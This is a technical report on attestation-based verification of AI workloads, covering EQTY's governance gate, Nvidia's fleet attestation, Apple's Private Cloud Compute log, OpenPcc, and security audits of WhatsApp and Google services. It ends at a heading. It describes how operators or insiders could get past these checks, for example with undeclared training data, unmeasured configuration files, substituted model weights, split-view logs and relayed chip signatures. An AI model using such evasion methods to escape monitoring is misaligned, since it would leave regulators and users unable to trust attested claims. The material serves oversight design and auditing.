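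A "notary" inside the enclave signs the record. Software called a governance gate then checks whether the run satisfies the customer's mandatory rules. If it doesn't, the gate halts the AI system and can alert the customer's other software. Otherwise, the system can issue a certificate that anyone can check in a web browser.

In the last step, according to Hedera's *Bringing trust to AI on next generation hardware from NVIDIA and Intel* (2025), the software compiles the enclave's attestations into manifests and anchors them to Hedera's public ledger with a permanent timestamp. If someone later extracts a chip's signing key, they could sign false certificates but could not backdate them on the ledger. The timestamp doesn't help if the thief already had the key when the certificate was registered, and the ledger has no record of runs that a company never registers.

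EQTY demonstrated the system on MindEye2, a model that uses brain scans to reconstruct what a person has seen. Morrison presents the results in *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*. The manifest for MindEye2 covered training, fine-tuning, benchmarks and use. An auditor could check the benchmark records without rerunning the tests or seeing the data. Morrison, who joined EQTY after working as a federal healthcare regulator, recalls that companies submitted their test reports to regulators as PDFs, some of them containing screenshots. She puts the system's cost at 10 per cent of the computing cost. She does not describe any attempt to produce a false manifest.

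### What the hardware signs and what the software adds

Morrison says ordinary attestation proves confidentiality and the environment in which code ran, and that EQTY's product adds proof of governance, correctness and computation. As in the earlier demonstrations, the hardware provides evidence of genuine chips and known firmware, along with a measurement of the virtual machine. If that measurement covers the notary and the governance gate, an outsider can confirm which versions of those programs ran. Everything else in the manifest depends on how those programs work, just as a weight hash depends on the loader that computes it.

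The MindEye2 manifest, for example, listed the computation as running on Intel and Nvidia chips in North Carolina. The chips' signatures can support the claim about the hardware. The attestation tokens described earlier identify a chip but contain no address, so the location must have come from another source. Morrison doesn't say what it was, but it may have been the cloud company's name for the region or a setting the operator typed in.

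Without the enclave, a record signed with EQTY's general software library may show only that the keyholder made a statement, not that the statement is true. The example script in EQTY Lab's *Model Signing* creates a new key, hashes a folder labelled as a model, declares the word "Output" to be the result and signs the record, all without running a model. EQTY Lab's README (2026) lists ordinary software keys among the library's default features and the notary as an option.

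Anyone who receives a manifest therefore has to check who signed it. EQTY Lab's *Signer* explains how to connect the library to the notary, but not what the notary checks before it signs. If the notary signed any record a program sent it, its signature would add little to the one in the example. To find out, a recipient would need to read the notary's source code and match it to the attested measurement. The recipient should also confirm that every expected signature is present, because when the library can't sign a model with the chosen key, it only logs a warning and continues.

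### A worked example: approved datasets only

Suppose a regulator has approved two datasets, A and B, and recorded their hashes. A company may fine-tune its model only on approved datasets. The governance gate reads the manifest and passes the run if the hash of every declared dataset is on the regulator's list. The table shows five things the company might do.

| What the company does | Result of the check | Does it obey the rule? |
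|---|---|---|
| Trains on A and B | Pass | Yes |
| Adds unapproved dataset C and declares it | Fail | No |
| Adds C without declaring it | Pass | No |
| Removes duplicates from A and trains on the rest | Fail | Probably |
| Starts from a model that someone else trained on C | Pass | Unclear |

Better engineering can fix the third case. The enclave could block every other route for undeclared data, and the notary could hash the data as the training program reads it instead of accepting the programmer's list. The measurement would then reveal any change to the software that enforces the rule.

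In the fourth case, removing even one duplicate changes the hash, so the check rejects a run that few regulators would object to. To avoid this, the company can record the cleaning as a separate step in the lineage graph, with A as its input and the shorter dataset as its output, and the gate can accept any dataset that descends from an approved one. But the regulator must then approve the cleaning program too, since a program described as removing duplicates could also add text from C.

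Cryptography can't settle the fifth case. The rule does not say whether "use" includes data that shaped the starting model. Whoever wrote the check assumed, perhaps without noticing, that it does not, and tested only the files labelled as datasets. The certificate would accurately show that the check ran and passed, while the regulator and the company disagreed about whether the company had complied.

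Compliance with real laws is harder to certify because it can depend on human judgment. EQTY says its product can check and enforce regulations such as the EU AI Act, which requires the training data of high-risk systems to be sufficiently representative for their intended purpose. A program can count how many patients in a dataset are over 70, but someone has to decide how many are enough for a particular diagnostic tool. A certificate of compliance with the Act is therefore only as reliable as that decision, and its readers need to know who made it and see the code that applies it.

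### The 400,000-fold performance claim

In July 2025, EQTY Lab (2025) announced that it had deployed Verifiable Compute on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. SCAN, a British cloud provider, supplied the hardware. According to the announcement, the other partners' work was still to come. The consulting firm Accenture planned to test and deploy the system in its Brussels laboratory for public-sector customers, and the results would then go on Hedera's ledger.

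The announcement also claimed a performance gain of more than 400,000 times over "conventional methods". Hedera specifies "conventional cryptographic methods" but labels its headline figure "Performance improvements on Blackwell", which could suggest that the chip caused the gain. Neither source identifies the method, task or hardware used for the comparison, or says whether the figure measures time or cost.

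EQTY probably got the 400,000-fold speedup by comparing its certificates with zero-knowledge proofs, which are a much slower way to prove a computation but do not rely on a chip maker. The AI model itself certainly did not run 400,000 times faster, since the protected mode slows a GPU slightly. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a preprint that reports 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model on one processor core, but notes that the preprint describes no experimental set-up and has not been peer-reviewed.

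A ratio of 400,000 is easy to reach with that one core as the baseline. A GPU that serves many users at once and produces 2,700 tokens per second would be 405,000 times faster. The L40S in the Cambridge test, at 202 tokens per second, would be only about 30,000 times faster. The ratio therefore depends heavily on the choice of hardware, though EQTY may have used a different baseline.

Even an accurate speed figure would compare methods with different guarantees. Unlike an enclave's certificate, a zero-knowledge proof remains valid even if Nvidia has mishandled its keys. Enclaves are faster because they rely on trust in the chip makers, so the figure is better understood as the speed lost by not trusting them.

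### Partners' statements and a successor

Verifiable Compute has no known independent evaluation. The published accounts come mostly from EQTY and its partners. AIwire's *EQTY Lab, Intel, and NVIDIA Introduce Verifiable Compute AI Framework* (2024) reprints EQTY's press release, in which an Intel vice-president says the product helps companies improve security and accountability. Nvidia's chief architect for confidential computing praises the technology in general in the same release, without mentioning EQTY. The security vendor NSFOCUS calls EQTY's wider suite the most comprehensive in AI governance, but it does so in a descriptive profile, not an evaluation. By contrast, NCC Group and CENSUS had at least examined the Google platform used in the Gemini pilot.

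It is also unclear how widely customers use the product. EQTY said in December 2024 that it had delivered the software to its first clients that month, without naming them. A year later, Hedera still referred to a launch in 2026.

In March 2026, EQTY Lab (2026) announced Verifiable Runtime, a successor designed for AI agents. It moves the policy checks from the main processor to Nvidia's BlueField, a separate processor with its own memory and signing keys, so an agent that takes over the host should not be able to alter the checks or forge the signatures. Some checks follow fixed rules, while others use AI "guardrail" models, which can misjudge the agent's behaviour.

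This design protects a company from its own agents. It does much less for a regulator who distrusts the company, because the company sets the policies and owns both processors. BlueField monitors the agent by reading the host's memory directly, which a confidential virtual machine normally prevents. EQTY does not explain whether the agent runs outside that protection or the virtual machine makes an exception for BlueField.

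### Nvidia's check on a fleet of chips

Nvidia makes a narrower claim for its own service, software for monitoring large numbers of GPUs that it announced in December 2025. Customers choose whether to install the software, which reports power use, temperature, errors and configuration but cannot change anything. Nvidia also said that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. According to Converge Digest, the company had made the service generally available as Fleet Intelligence by May 2026.

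The released version includes attestation. According to Nvidia, a program on each server collects the GPU's signed measurements and sends them to NRAS, Nvidia's verifier, daily or on demand. Passing this check shows that the GPU is genuine and its firmware is unaltered. Attestation works on Blackwell and Rubin chips, while Hopper chips such as the H100 get only the monitoring.

Fleet Intelligence borrows this procedure from confidential computing but does not use the protected mode. According to Nvidia's installation instructions, Fleet Intelligence's attestation applies to systems with confidential computing switched off. Nvidia's documentation for the underlying software lists a confidential virtual machine as a requirement for confidential computing attestation, but only a supported GPU for general GPU attestation. Fleet Intelligence therefore provides the chip claim and part of the software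 claim, but no evidence about the virtual machine, the model or the policy.

Even so, the chip claim could help count GPUs. If 10,000 different GPUs each sign a fresh random number, their owner has access to at least 10,000 genuine chips. The owner may have more, and the signatures do not show what any chip is computing.

### From chip identity to location

Governments want to know where chips are because American export controls restrict sales of advanced GPUs to China, and smugglers have reportedly moved some there through other countries. Fleet Intelligence groups machines that share a location into "compute zones". The operator probably enters this location rather than having the software measure it, since Nvidia's release notes mention that the zone can be set on the monitoring program.

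Nvidia told Wccftech that it had also privately demonstrated "location verification technology" that indicates the country where a chip is operating. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* cites unnamed people who said the prototype used confidential-computing features and the round-trip time of messages to Nvidia's attestation servers. Those features may be only the GPU's signing keys, which would fit with a service that leaves the protected mode off. Neither of Nvidia's posts about the monitoring service describes the timing method.

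Timing matters because a signature alone doesn't show where a chip is. An owner could keep a GPU in Shenzhen and relay its messages through a computer in Malaysia. The signature would still be valid, and the internet address would be Malaysian. Nvidia's terms for confidential computing allow the company to collect both the address and the certificate that identifies the GPU, but a check based on these would not detect the relay.

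A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance. If a server in Singapore sends a random number to the GPU and gets a signed answer within 10 milliseconds, the GPU is no more than 1,000 kilometres away and can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. Relaying the message only delays the answer. To make the GPU seem closer than it is, the owner would have to extract its key and sign with it near the server.

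A slow answer is harder to interpret, because the network may be congested or the GPU may take a long time to sign. If signing takes 40 milliseconds, even a GPU next door to the server can't answer in 10 milliseconds. Nvidia could subtract the usual signing time, but every millisecond of uncertainty adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance. Timing is also hard to use near national borders. The Malaysian city of Johor Bahru is so close to Singapore that response times from the two would differ by a fraction of a millisecond.

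The software is also optional, and a smuggler has no reason to install it. Tom's Hardware points out that Nvidia couldn't switch off smuggled chips even if the service revealed them. An export rule could make the service more useful by requiring buyers to enrol every chip and treating a chip that stops reporting as missing. Officials would then probably need to visit to find out whether the owner had smuggled the chip, retired it or moved it to a data centre with no outside connection.

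## Apple's public log of server software

Nvidia's fleet service is optional, but Apple built its check into its customers' devices. Apple Intelligence is the company's set of AI features, and Private Cloud Compute handles the requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Before sending a request, the device checks whether the server's attested software is on a public list, and it withholds the data if it isn't.

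Apple's public list of server software is a transparency log, the kind of append-only record that the Cambridge team proposed for audit results. WhatsApp and Google run comparable services, but Apple gives outsiders the most developed means of checking its claims.

### What a device checks before it sends a prompt

*Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 post introducing the system, sets five requirements. Servers must keep no user data after answering a request, technical barriers must enforce this, Apple's staff must be unable to bypass those barriers, an attacker must be unable to single out one user, and outsiders must be able to verify all of this.

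1. Apple builds a version of the server software and enters its measurements in the log.

2. A server starts up and runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that server. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor in Apple's chips, guards the keys that decrypt requests.

3. The user's device asks for a server. A load balancer, which spreads the work across the data centre, offers a small set of servers that are likely to be free.

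4. The device checks each server's certificate and compares its attested measurements with the log.

5. The device encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can read it.

6. A server answers and deletes the data.

The servers have no remote login and no debugging tools. Their activity logs can contain only fields that Apple specified beforehand, because an engineer fixing a fault might otherwise copy users' data by accident.

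Apple also promises to publish the finished programs that the servers run, within 90 days of the log entry. A device may therefore trust a build for up to 90 days before anyone outside the company can inspect it, and a malicious build could collect prompts during that time. The log does not prevent a secret change to the software, but it does deter one, because Apple could not later remove the entry without detection, and an entry whose software never appeared would be conspicuous.

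### How an append-only log works

Transparency logs use a hash tree because nobody could be sure that a plain published list was the same as yesterday's. The operator hashes every entry, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains, called the root. IETF's *Key Transparency Protocol* (2025), a draft internet standard for such logs, defines each parent in the tree as the hash of its two children's combined values. Changing any entry therefore changes the root. The operator signs the current state of the log, and this signed statement is called a checkpoint.

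Suppose a log has eight entries and a device needs to check that entry 3 is among them. The operator sends an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes of entry 4, of the pair 1–2 and of the group 5–8. The device hashes entry 3 and combines the result with those three hashes in that order. If the final hash matches the signed root, entry 3 is in the log. To forge a proof, the operator would have to find a second input with the same hash.

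The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, so it grows very slowly. With 32-byte hashes, the sizes are as follows.

| Entries in the log | Hashes in the proof | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 96 bytes |
| 1,024 | 10 | 320 bytes |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 1,073,741,824 | 30 | 960 bytes |

Sending the hashes of all 1,048,576 entries would take about 33.6 megabytes, so a phone can check a very large log at almost no cost. (Apple compares its log to the more elaborate structure behind its iMessage key verification, so its own proofs may differ in size.)

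The device needs a consistency proof to check that the operator hasn't changed older entries, because an inclusion proof doesn't show this. Suppose the device saved the root when the log had six entries, and the log now has eight. The operator sends the hashes of the group 1–4, the pair 5–6 and the pair 7–8. The device combines the first two, which should give the old root, and then all three, which should give the new one. If both match, the first six entries are unchanged. If the operator had rewritten entry 2, no single hash for the group 1–4 could satisfy both checks.

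An operator can pass both tests and still cheat by keeping two logs. One log, shown to certain users' devices, could include a build that secretly records prompts, while the other, shown to researchers, omits it. The devices would receive valid inclusion proofs, and each log would grow consistently. This fraud, called a split view, can be detected only if someone shown one log compares checkpoints with someone shown the other. Two signed checkpoints with the same number of entries but different roots prove that the operator presented different logs.

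The usual remedy is to use witnesses. OSS NA's *The Architecture of Accountability* (2026), a set of conference slides, describes them as independent parties that prevent split views by verifying the log's consistency. A witness signs a checkpoint only if it extends the last one that witness signed. If devices require signatures from three of five witnesses, for example, an operator can't maintain two versions of the log without corrupting at least one witness.

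Apple's rules for outside companies that log website certificates forbid a log from presenting conflicting views to different parties. For its own server log, Apple gives researchers a tool that verifies consistency, but the tool can check only the copy of the log that the researcher receives. Apple's 2024 posts don't describe any independent witnesses. Users can view some transparency data on their own devices, according to the contents list of Apple's security guide, as recorded in *Change record* (2026) by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' documents. Researchers who collected this data from many users might be able to detect conflicting views by comparing it with the public log.

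### A flaw in logged software

Later in 2024, Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announced a Virtual Research Environment, which runs the server software, with minor changes, on an ordinary Mac. Researchers can list the builds in the log, download them, start one, run demonstration models on it and modify the software. Apple also released the source code of some components under a limited licence, including the program on the user's device that enforces the log check.

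In 2024, Apple offered rewards of up to $1 million for remotely running code of the attacker's choice with any privileges, $250,000 for remotely obtaining a user's request data, and $100,000 for running unattested code from a privileged position on the network. The last is the closest to what a dishonest operator would want, since unattested code on an approved server would defeat the purpose of the log.

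*Beyond Prompt Injection* (July 2026), by the security firm Sentry, reported that one of the firm's researchers had used these tools to find a serious flaw in the program that sets up a server at start-up. An attacker who could supply the server's configuration could write files with full privileges and redirect some of the server's activity records to their own machine. In the source code Apple had published, the function that should have validated part of the configuration was empty. Apple awarded the researcher $150,000.

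The finding partly supports Apple's approach, because an outsider found the flaw using software that most companies would have kept private. But the vulnerable code was part of Apple's official software, so checking the measurement would not have revealed the flaw. A log entry proves that Apple disclosed a build, but not that anyone reviewed it. The attack is also a concern for governance because the people who run a server are best placed to supply its configuration.

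*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) defines three levels of transparency according to who examines a component: the company that made it, an outside party or the wider community. These levels can be used to distinguish disclosing software from reviewing it. The wider community can examine the builds Apple publishes, but users can't tell from this how many people have examined a particular build or how carefully.

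The research environment replaces the Secure Enclave with a virtual one, so a researcher working on a Mac can test Apple's software but not the chip that protects the keys used to sign attestations.

### Photographing the servers

Apple relies on inspection to verify the hardware. It inventories each server's components and photographs them at high resolution before sealing the case and activating a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams compare records from independent sources, and an outside observer monitors the process. The server must pass these checks before it receives the certificate that users' devices require.

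Unlike Nvidia, Apple plans for sophisticated physical attacks, in which someone with access to a server defeats some of its hardware protections. Apple defends against these attacks partly by limiting what the attacker could gain. Requests carry no information that identifies the user, a relay run by another company hides the user's internet address, and each device encrypts its request for only a few servers. An attacker who takes over one server can therefore read a small portion of the traffic but can't choose which users it comes from.

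This works for privacy, where the harm depends on how many requests leak, but it is much less useful to a regulator who wants true reports. A company that could extract the key from one server in a thousand might use that key to sign false statements about any number of computations.

The anonymity could also help a regulator, because a company that can't tell who sent a request can't reserve its approved servers for the inspector, as the operator in the compressed-copy example might. An inspector could pose as an ordinary customer, although the software that processes the prompts might still identify the inspector from the text.

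The inspections rely on Apple wanting to find tampering. Its threat model covers intruders, corrupt suppliers and rogue employees, but not Apple itself. A regulator that suspected the chip owner would need its own people to take the photographs and keep the records. Apple's procedure still shows that a company can inspect servers this closely as part of its normal deployment.

### Apple's software on Google's machines

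At first, Apple designed the chips, ran the servers, issued their certificates, and wrote both the log and the software on the devices that consult it. In June 2026, Apple announced that some requests would run on Google's cloud, which now handles the most demanding tasks. Apple's newest models draw on the technology behind Google's Gemini.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists the components of these servers as Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs in protected mode and Google's Titan security chip. NVIDIA specifies that the GPUs are from its Blackwell generation. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that servers built on Apple's own chips would keep running alongside the new ones.

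Three features of the new design go beyond an ordinary confidential virtual machine. First, Apple treats the host's firmware and operating system as software it must also disclose, rather than relying on the enclave alone to keep out the host. Google Cloud says the two companies developed an open-source version of the host software for this purpose. Second, Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the service, which makes it harder to add one unnoticed. Third, where a compromised component could leak user data, the attestation must rely on roots of trust from at least two independent vendors.

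The third feature is the most useful for governance. In the Gemini pilot, Google's services both signed and verified the attestation. On the new platform, anyone who wanted to misrepresent one of these critical components would have to defeat two makers' hardware or persuade both makers to help. But Apple still controls the software completely, and its devices trust only software it has approved, so the extra signatures do little for a user who distrusts Apple's code.

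The Google version was incomplete when Apple announced it. According to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026), dated 8 June, Apple planned to add the full set of protections gradually during testing. Apple also promised to publish all the software, give researchers access to live servers in a research mode, and add the Google version to its security guide later in the year. Apple revised the guide on 7 July, but the contents list that ConductAtlas recorded has no chapter named after Google's cloud. It is unclear whether Apple has since finished the protections. Until it does, the original system on Apple's chips is better documented.

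### OpenPcc, a version for anyone's servers

A company without its own chips can't copy Apple's original design. *OpenPcc*, a research paper from June 2026, rebuilds the idea with hardware that anyone can buy. Its main criticism is that Apple both operates the service and vouches for it, so users have no independent protection against a fault or a dishonest insider at Apple.

The prototype runs Meta's Llama-3 8B in a confidential virtual machine on an Intel processor with TDX, connected to one H100. It follows much the same attestation sequence as the H100 server described earlier, with Intel's Trust Authority as the verifier. A gateway stores the resulting token and passes it to users, so the server doesn't have to repeat the attestation for each user. The gateway also forwards encrypted requests, which it can't read.

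Before sending a prompt, the user's software verifies Intel's signature, compares the token's contents with a policy, and confirms that the public key it received is the one tied to the token. The last check prevents someone on the network from substituting their own key.

The paper separates the overhead of these steps from that of ordinary networking by running the same service with the protections off. It measures 50 requests for each of 16 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests.

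| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Obtaining a fresh attestation token | 2.03 seconds, or 3.3 seconds from a cold start |
| The user's three checks | 1.53 milliseconds |
| Extra delay before the first token of an answer | 6.73% (median), 28.9% (worst case) |
| Loss of speed after the first token | 3.78% (median) |

An attestation token lasts five minutes, so the two seconds attestation takes can be spread over many requests. The prototype produces 88 text tokens per second for a single user. At 128 tokens per answer, that is about 206 answers in five minutes, and attestation adds about 11 milliseconds to each. The worst delay came with a single request with a short prompt, when the GPU had little work to do. With 64 long requests at once, the first text token took 2,722 milliseconds instead of 2,700.

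These figures are consistent with the 6.9 per cent slowdown that Zhu and colleagues measured for a model of the same size. They are far below the fivefold overhead that the Cambridge team estimated for its audits on GPU enclaves, although that estimate concerned a different system. Attestation for every user appears practical on standard hardware, at least for a small model on one GPU.

The prototype's security is less complete than the paper's comparison table suggests. The table gives *OpenPcc* full marks on all seven criteria, including reproducible builds and user anonymity. But according to the section on future work, the prototype lacks a reproducible image, a relay to hide users' addresses, and a transparency log. It therefore demonstrates the check on a server but not the public log that makes Apple's check valuable. The table also lists Google's service as separating the operator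 from the root of trust, while the text says it does not.

The user's software also accepts an unpatched processor, one with the status "OutOfDate". The security analysis relies on measurements of the firmware, operating system and application, but the description of the prototype's checks mentions only the firmware measurement for the virtual machine. If the software checks no other measurements of the virtual machine, a provider could alter the application and still pass. The listed checks don't include a hash of the model's weights either, so a user can't confirm that the model is Llama-3.

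According to the paper, nobody has yet achieved a reproducible build of an entire virtual machine at production scale. A log shared by many operators would also have to support many approved versions at once and provide a way to withdraw bad ones. An append-only log can't delete a build after someone finds a flaw in it, so clients need an expiry date or a separate list of withdrawn builds.

### Adapting the log for a regulator

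A regulator that wanted to use a log like Apple's would first have to find someone to enforce the check that servers run only logged software. Apple can build this check into every supported device because it writes the operating system. Most AI companies reach their users through web browsers and their own apps, and a company under inspection could weaken the check in its own app through an update. Apple could do the same on its devices, although it has published the relevant source code. The regulator could require the company to accept independently written apps, or ask browser makers and large business customers to build in the check.

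Not everyone would have to run an independent check. Suppose every app requests an attestation report, but only one in a hundred verifies it honestly and the operator can't tell which. An operator who diverted 1,000 requests at random to an unlisted server would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of avoiding every app that verifies honestly. Detection would still do little good unless users had somewhere to report the failure and the regulator acted on it.

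Apple publishes its server software, but an AI laboratory may regard the code that runs its models as a trade secret, as Google did in the Gemini pilot. The laboratory could log only a hash of the code, which reveals nothing about its contents, and let an auditor read the code in private. The auditor would then sign a statement that includes the hash and describes what they examined. IETF's *SCITT Architecture* (2023), a draft standard for software supply chains, supports this kind of record. Each statement identifies its author, goes into an append-only log and comes with proof of registration. Users' software could refuse to connect to a server unless the log held both the laboratory's entry and the auditor's.

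The auditor would have to know that the code they read produced the program that runs. Reproducible builds are one way to show this. In *Transparency has value*, deeglaze argues that supplying the source with a packaged set of build tools can show it even when the build isn't reproducible. A laboratory might accept this more readily, since only the auditor would need to see the source and tools.

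The regulator would also want entries for AI models. Apple protects its model files against alteration in the same way as its code, but it has promised to publish only the operating system, applications and other executable software, not the model weights. Apple's security guide also describes settings and files that servers can receive after they start. To enforce a rule about which model a company may deploy, the regulator would need the log to include the weight hash, any supplementary weights and the standing instructions, and the servers to refuse anything else.

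This mechanism applies to a model that serves the public, because users' devices can withhold their data from unlogged software. A training run has no such users, so someone else would have to enforce logging. The owner of a licensed dataset could release the decryption key only to logged training software, or a cloud company could decline to host a model whose weights have no logged training record. Neither measure would constrain a laboratory that owns its data and servers.

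## What outside auditors found in deployed services

Google and WhatsApp's owner, Meta, both run services like Apple's and hired security firms to look for faults in them. These firms tested more than the governance pilots did. They read private source code and looked for ways a dishonest employee could defeat the system.

*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports Trail of Bits' audit of the service that summarises WhatsApp users' messages. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports NCC Group's audit of the Google service that handles AI tasks too demanding for a phone. A third firm, CENSUS, did a feasibility study rather than an audit of a client's product. It built its own attestation procedure on Google Cloud to find out whether an outsider could verify an Intel processor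 and an Nvidia GPU together.

| | WhatsApp Private Processing | Google Private AI Compute | Google Cloud with TDX and H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Trail of Bits | NCC Group | CENSUS |
| Date | February 2025 | April to September 2025 | Report of April 2025 |
| Effort | Six consultants, 12 engineer-weeks | Ten consultants, 100 person-days | Not stated |
| Main exclusions | Physical attacks, AMD and Nvidia firmware and drivers | AMD's confidential-computing platform, phone apps | None listed, but no attacks on the chips reported |
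| Findings | 28 | 11 | Not numbered |
| Check of the fixes | Five engineer-days | None reported | None reported |

NCC Group spent 15 of its 100 days on the public summary. The firm also audited WhatsApp, as its *Public Report* (2025) describes. That audit took 115 person-days, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks*. heise online's *Writing Help* counts 49 vulnerabilities across the two WhatsApp reports, 21 of them from NCC Group, though both firms may have found some of the same ones.

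### How each service checks its servers

A WhatsApp request first passes through an outside relay, as in Apple's system. It then reaches the orchestrator, a confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor. The user's app checks the orchestrator's attestation and ends the connection if the check fails. The orchestrator sends the messages to a second machine, which summarizes them, and then sends the summary to a third, which checks its quality. The second and third machines each have an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100. The orchestrator verifies them on the user's behalf, so the user depends on its code to do this correctly.

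According to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), any attempt to weaken the protection must either stop the system or become publicly discoverable. The design must withstand attacks by Meta's own engineers, among others.

Google's service requires users to trust the company more. The phone encrypts its request with a public key, and an internal Google system holds the matching private key. That system decrypts requests only for servers authorised by Borg Prime, the program that coordinates work across Google's network. Borg Prime checks a server's attestation before authorising it, but users have only Google's assurance that it has done so.

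The AI model runs on Google's own chips, tensor processing units. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the system protects users well against a rogue administrator but that Google as an organisation could still expose their data. They consider this unavoidable, because a chip's designer can make it copy the data it processes, and cryptographic methods that would hide the data from the chip are far too slow for AI.

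The same argument applies to Nvidia, which could build such a channel into its GPUs. But Nvidia does not operate WhatsApp's servers, so Meta could not use the channel without Nvidia's help. Nvidia's customers can also verify a GPU's report without a central gatekeeper like Borg Prime. Most of NCC Group's findings concern software and network protocols that could have the same faults on any chip, so they are not evidence of how well Nvidia's protected mode works.

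### Data outside the measurement

When a WhatsApp virtual machine started, the host gave it a disk of configuration files that the measurement did not cover. One file set options for a program with full privileges. Hess and colleagues found that an insider could alter this file to make the machine run code of their choice, which could copy out users' messages. The app would still have accepted the attestation because the measured software was unchanged.

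The host also supplied tables that describe the machine's hardware and can contain small programs. The measurement did not cover these tables either. The auditors gave a test machine a false table and used it to write a value into memory that the host should not have been able to reach.

To fix one fault, Meta made the machine accept only a fixed list of options and reject values that are too long or contain unexpected characters. To fix the other, which involved the hardware tables, Meta added the hash of the expected table to the measurement, and the start-up program now rejects any other table. Trail of Bits concludes from these cases that an enclave must either measure each piece of data it loads or treat it as potentially hostile.

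The rule applies to the hashing loader in the compressed-copy example, whose measurement was e220. Suppose the loader reads a settings file from the host, and one setting can name a file of supplementary weights. The operator keeps the approved loader and main weights but names a supplementary file that makes the model less cautious. The regulator still receives e220 for the software and 7c1e for the weights, although the company now serves a different model. The developer could prevent this by adding the hashes of the settings and supplementary weights to the report, or by removing the setting. A correct measurement does not show what it omits, so the regulator has to read the loader's code to find such inputs.

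NCC Group suspected a similar gap at Google. Its auditors could not readily tell whether some programs used configuration packages that contained security settings but were missing from Google's transparency log. They recommended that Google add any such packages to the log.

CENSUS describes another gap, which affects Nvidia's GPUs. The GPU's report covers its firmware, but the driver that loads this firmware runs in the virtual machine. A tampered driver could interfere with the encrypted session between processor and GPU. The processor's attestation must therefore show that nobody has altered the driver, even if its version matches Nvidia's published list.

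### Checks that passed too easily

Trail of Bits rated eight of the WhatsApp faults as high severity. Only two of them involved unmeasured inputs.

| Fault | Possible consequence | Status after review |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration disk not measured | An insider's code runs under a valid attestation | Fixed |
| Hardware tables not measured | The host reaches protected memory | Fixed |
| No fresh random number in the attestation | A thief with one enclave's key can impersonate it indefinitely | Fixed |
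| Processor's stated patch level not checked against AMD's certificate | Compromised old firmware passes as current | Fixed |
| App accepts any genuine AMD processor | A key stolen from a chip anywhere can vouch for a false server | Partly fixed |
| GPU attestation not checked | A fake device passes as a protected GPU | Fixed |
| Outsiders cannot rebuild the software | Reviewers miss a hidden change | Partly fixed |
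| Categories of log entry not enforced | Researchers miss software that handles user data | Fixed |

The missing GPU check is the finding most relevant to demonstrations on Nvidia's chips. Meta's design called for the orchestrator to verify the GPUs' attestation reports, but the software that Trail of Bits examined neither requested nor checked them. It turned on the protected mode without obtaining proof that a genuine GPU was in that mode. Meta has since made the virtual machine check the GPUs before it starts the service, but at the time of the fix review it had not added a check for certificates that Nvidia had revoked. Hess and colleagues recommended another review once the GPU attestation system was complete.

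The app accepted any AMD processor, which was dangerous because stolen keys from some of these processors are freely available online and AMD still issues certificates for them. Meta now records its servers' processors when it enrols them and publishes hashes of their certificates. Hess and colleagues say this does not fully establish where a processor came from or whether anyone has tampered with it. A regulator could require companies to declare their chips in advance and reject reports from any others, but it would still have difficulty detecting a chip that someone had compromised before it was declared.

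The severity ratings reflect the risk to users' privacy, and a regulator might rank the faults differently. Meta's log includes hashes of its model weights and, according to NCC Group, of its prompts. Outside reviewers can inspect the weights under a non-disclosure agreement. Trail of Bits found that the check on these private files could fail silently. It rated the fault low severity, but the fault would be one of the most serious for a regulator who wants to know which model is running. Meta fixed the fault, and a test confirmed that the service no longer starts if the check fails.

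An insider could also have hidden malicious code in the weights, because Meta stored them in a file format that can contain programs. Reviewers would have struggled to find the code in what looked like a file of numbers. Meta switched to software that does not load files in this format.

Another fault that remains is that the hash of the private files does not preserve the file structure, so it may not distinguish between two arrangements of the same data. Hess and colleagues list this as resolved in their summary but as unresolved in their detailed review, where Meta replies that the files cannot run unmeasured code. That answer addresses the risk to messages, but a regulator would also want to know whether rearranging the files could change the model's behaviour.

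NCC Group found checks at Google that could pass when they should have failed. A function in the software that sets up secure sessions reported success even when it had received no successful attestation to verify. Anderson and colleagues say this should not happen in normal operation, but a fault elsewhere could trigger it. A tool for inspecting the transparency log repeated false input and signalled that nothing was wrong, which could have led an auditor to accept a forged entry. Google says it has since fixed the tool. Google's instructions also did not explain how to confirm that a signing key was genuine, so an auditor who followed them could have approved entries signed by anyone.

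Ordinary use rarely exposes such faults, because an honest server supplies the right data and passes the check. Trail of Bits says that many of the WhatsApp faults would have been revealed by negative testing, in which testers supply bad input and see whether the system rejects it.

### Finding out who sent a request

Three medium-severity faults could have let Meta identify the sender of an anonymous request. Two of them would have let Meta mark a chosen user's later requests by giving that user a different encryption key or configuration from everyone else's. Meta fixed all three. Such faults matter for governance because they could reveal which requests come from an inspector.

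Two of NCC Group's 11 findings on Google's service concerned the identification of users. In one, a Google insider could try to link a request to a user by comparing the time of the request with the time the user obtained permission to connect. This would be easiest when few people were using the service. Google replied that the number of users makes such matching difficult. Four other findings concerned flaws that could make the service unavailable, and the remaining five concerned crash logs, the session software and the keys in users' phones. NCC Group rated none of the 11 above medium.

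Some leaks would remain even if the software were checked perfectly. Hess and colleagues describe a model trained to give unusually long answers whenever a message contains certain words. Encryption hides the text of an answer but not its length, so an insider watching the network could tell which requests contained those words. Meta did not fix this, because it considered the attack difficult and the leak small.

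### Software that outsiders cannot rebuild

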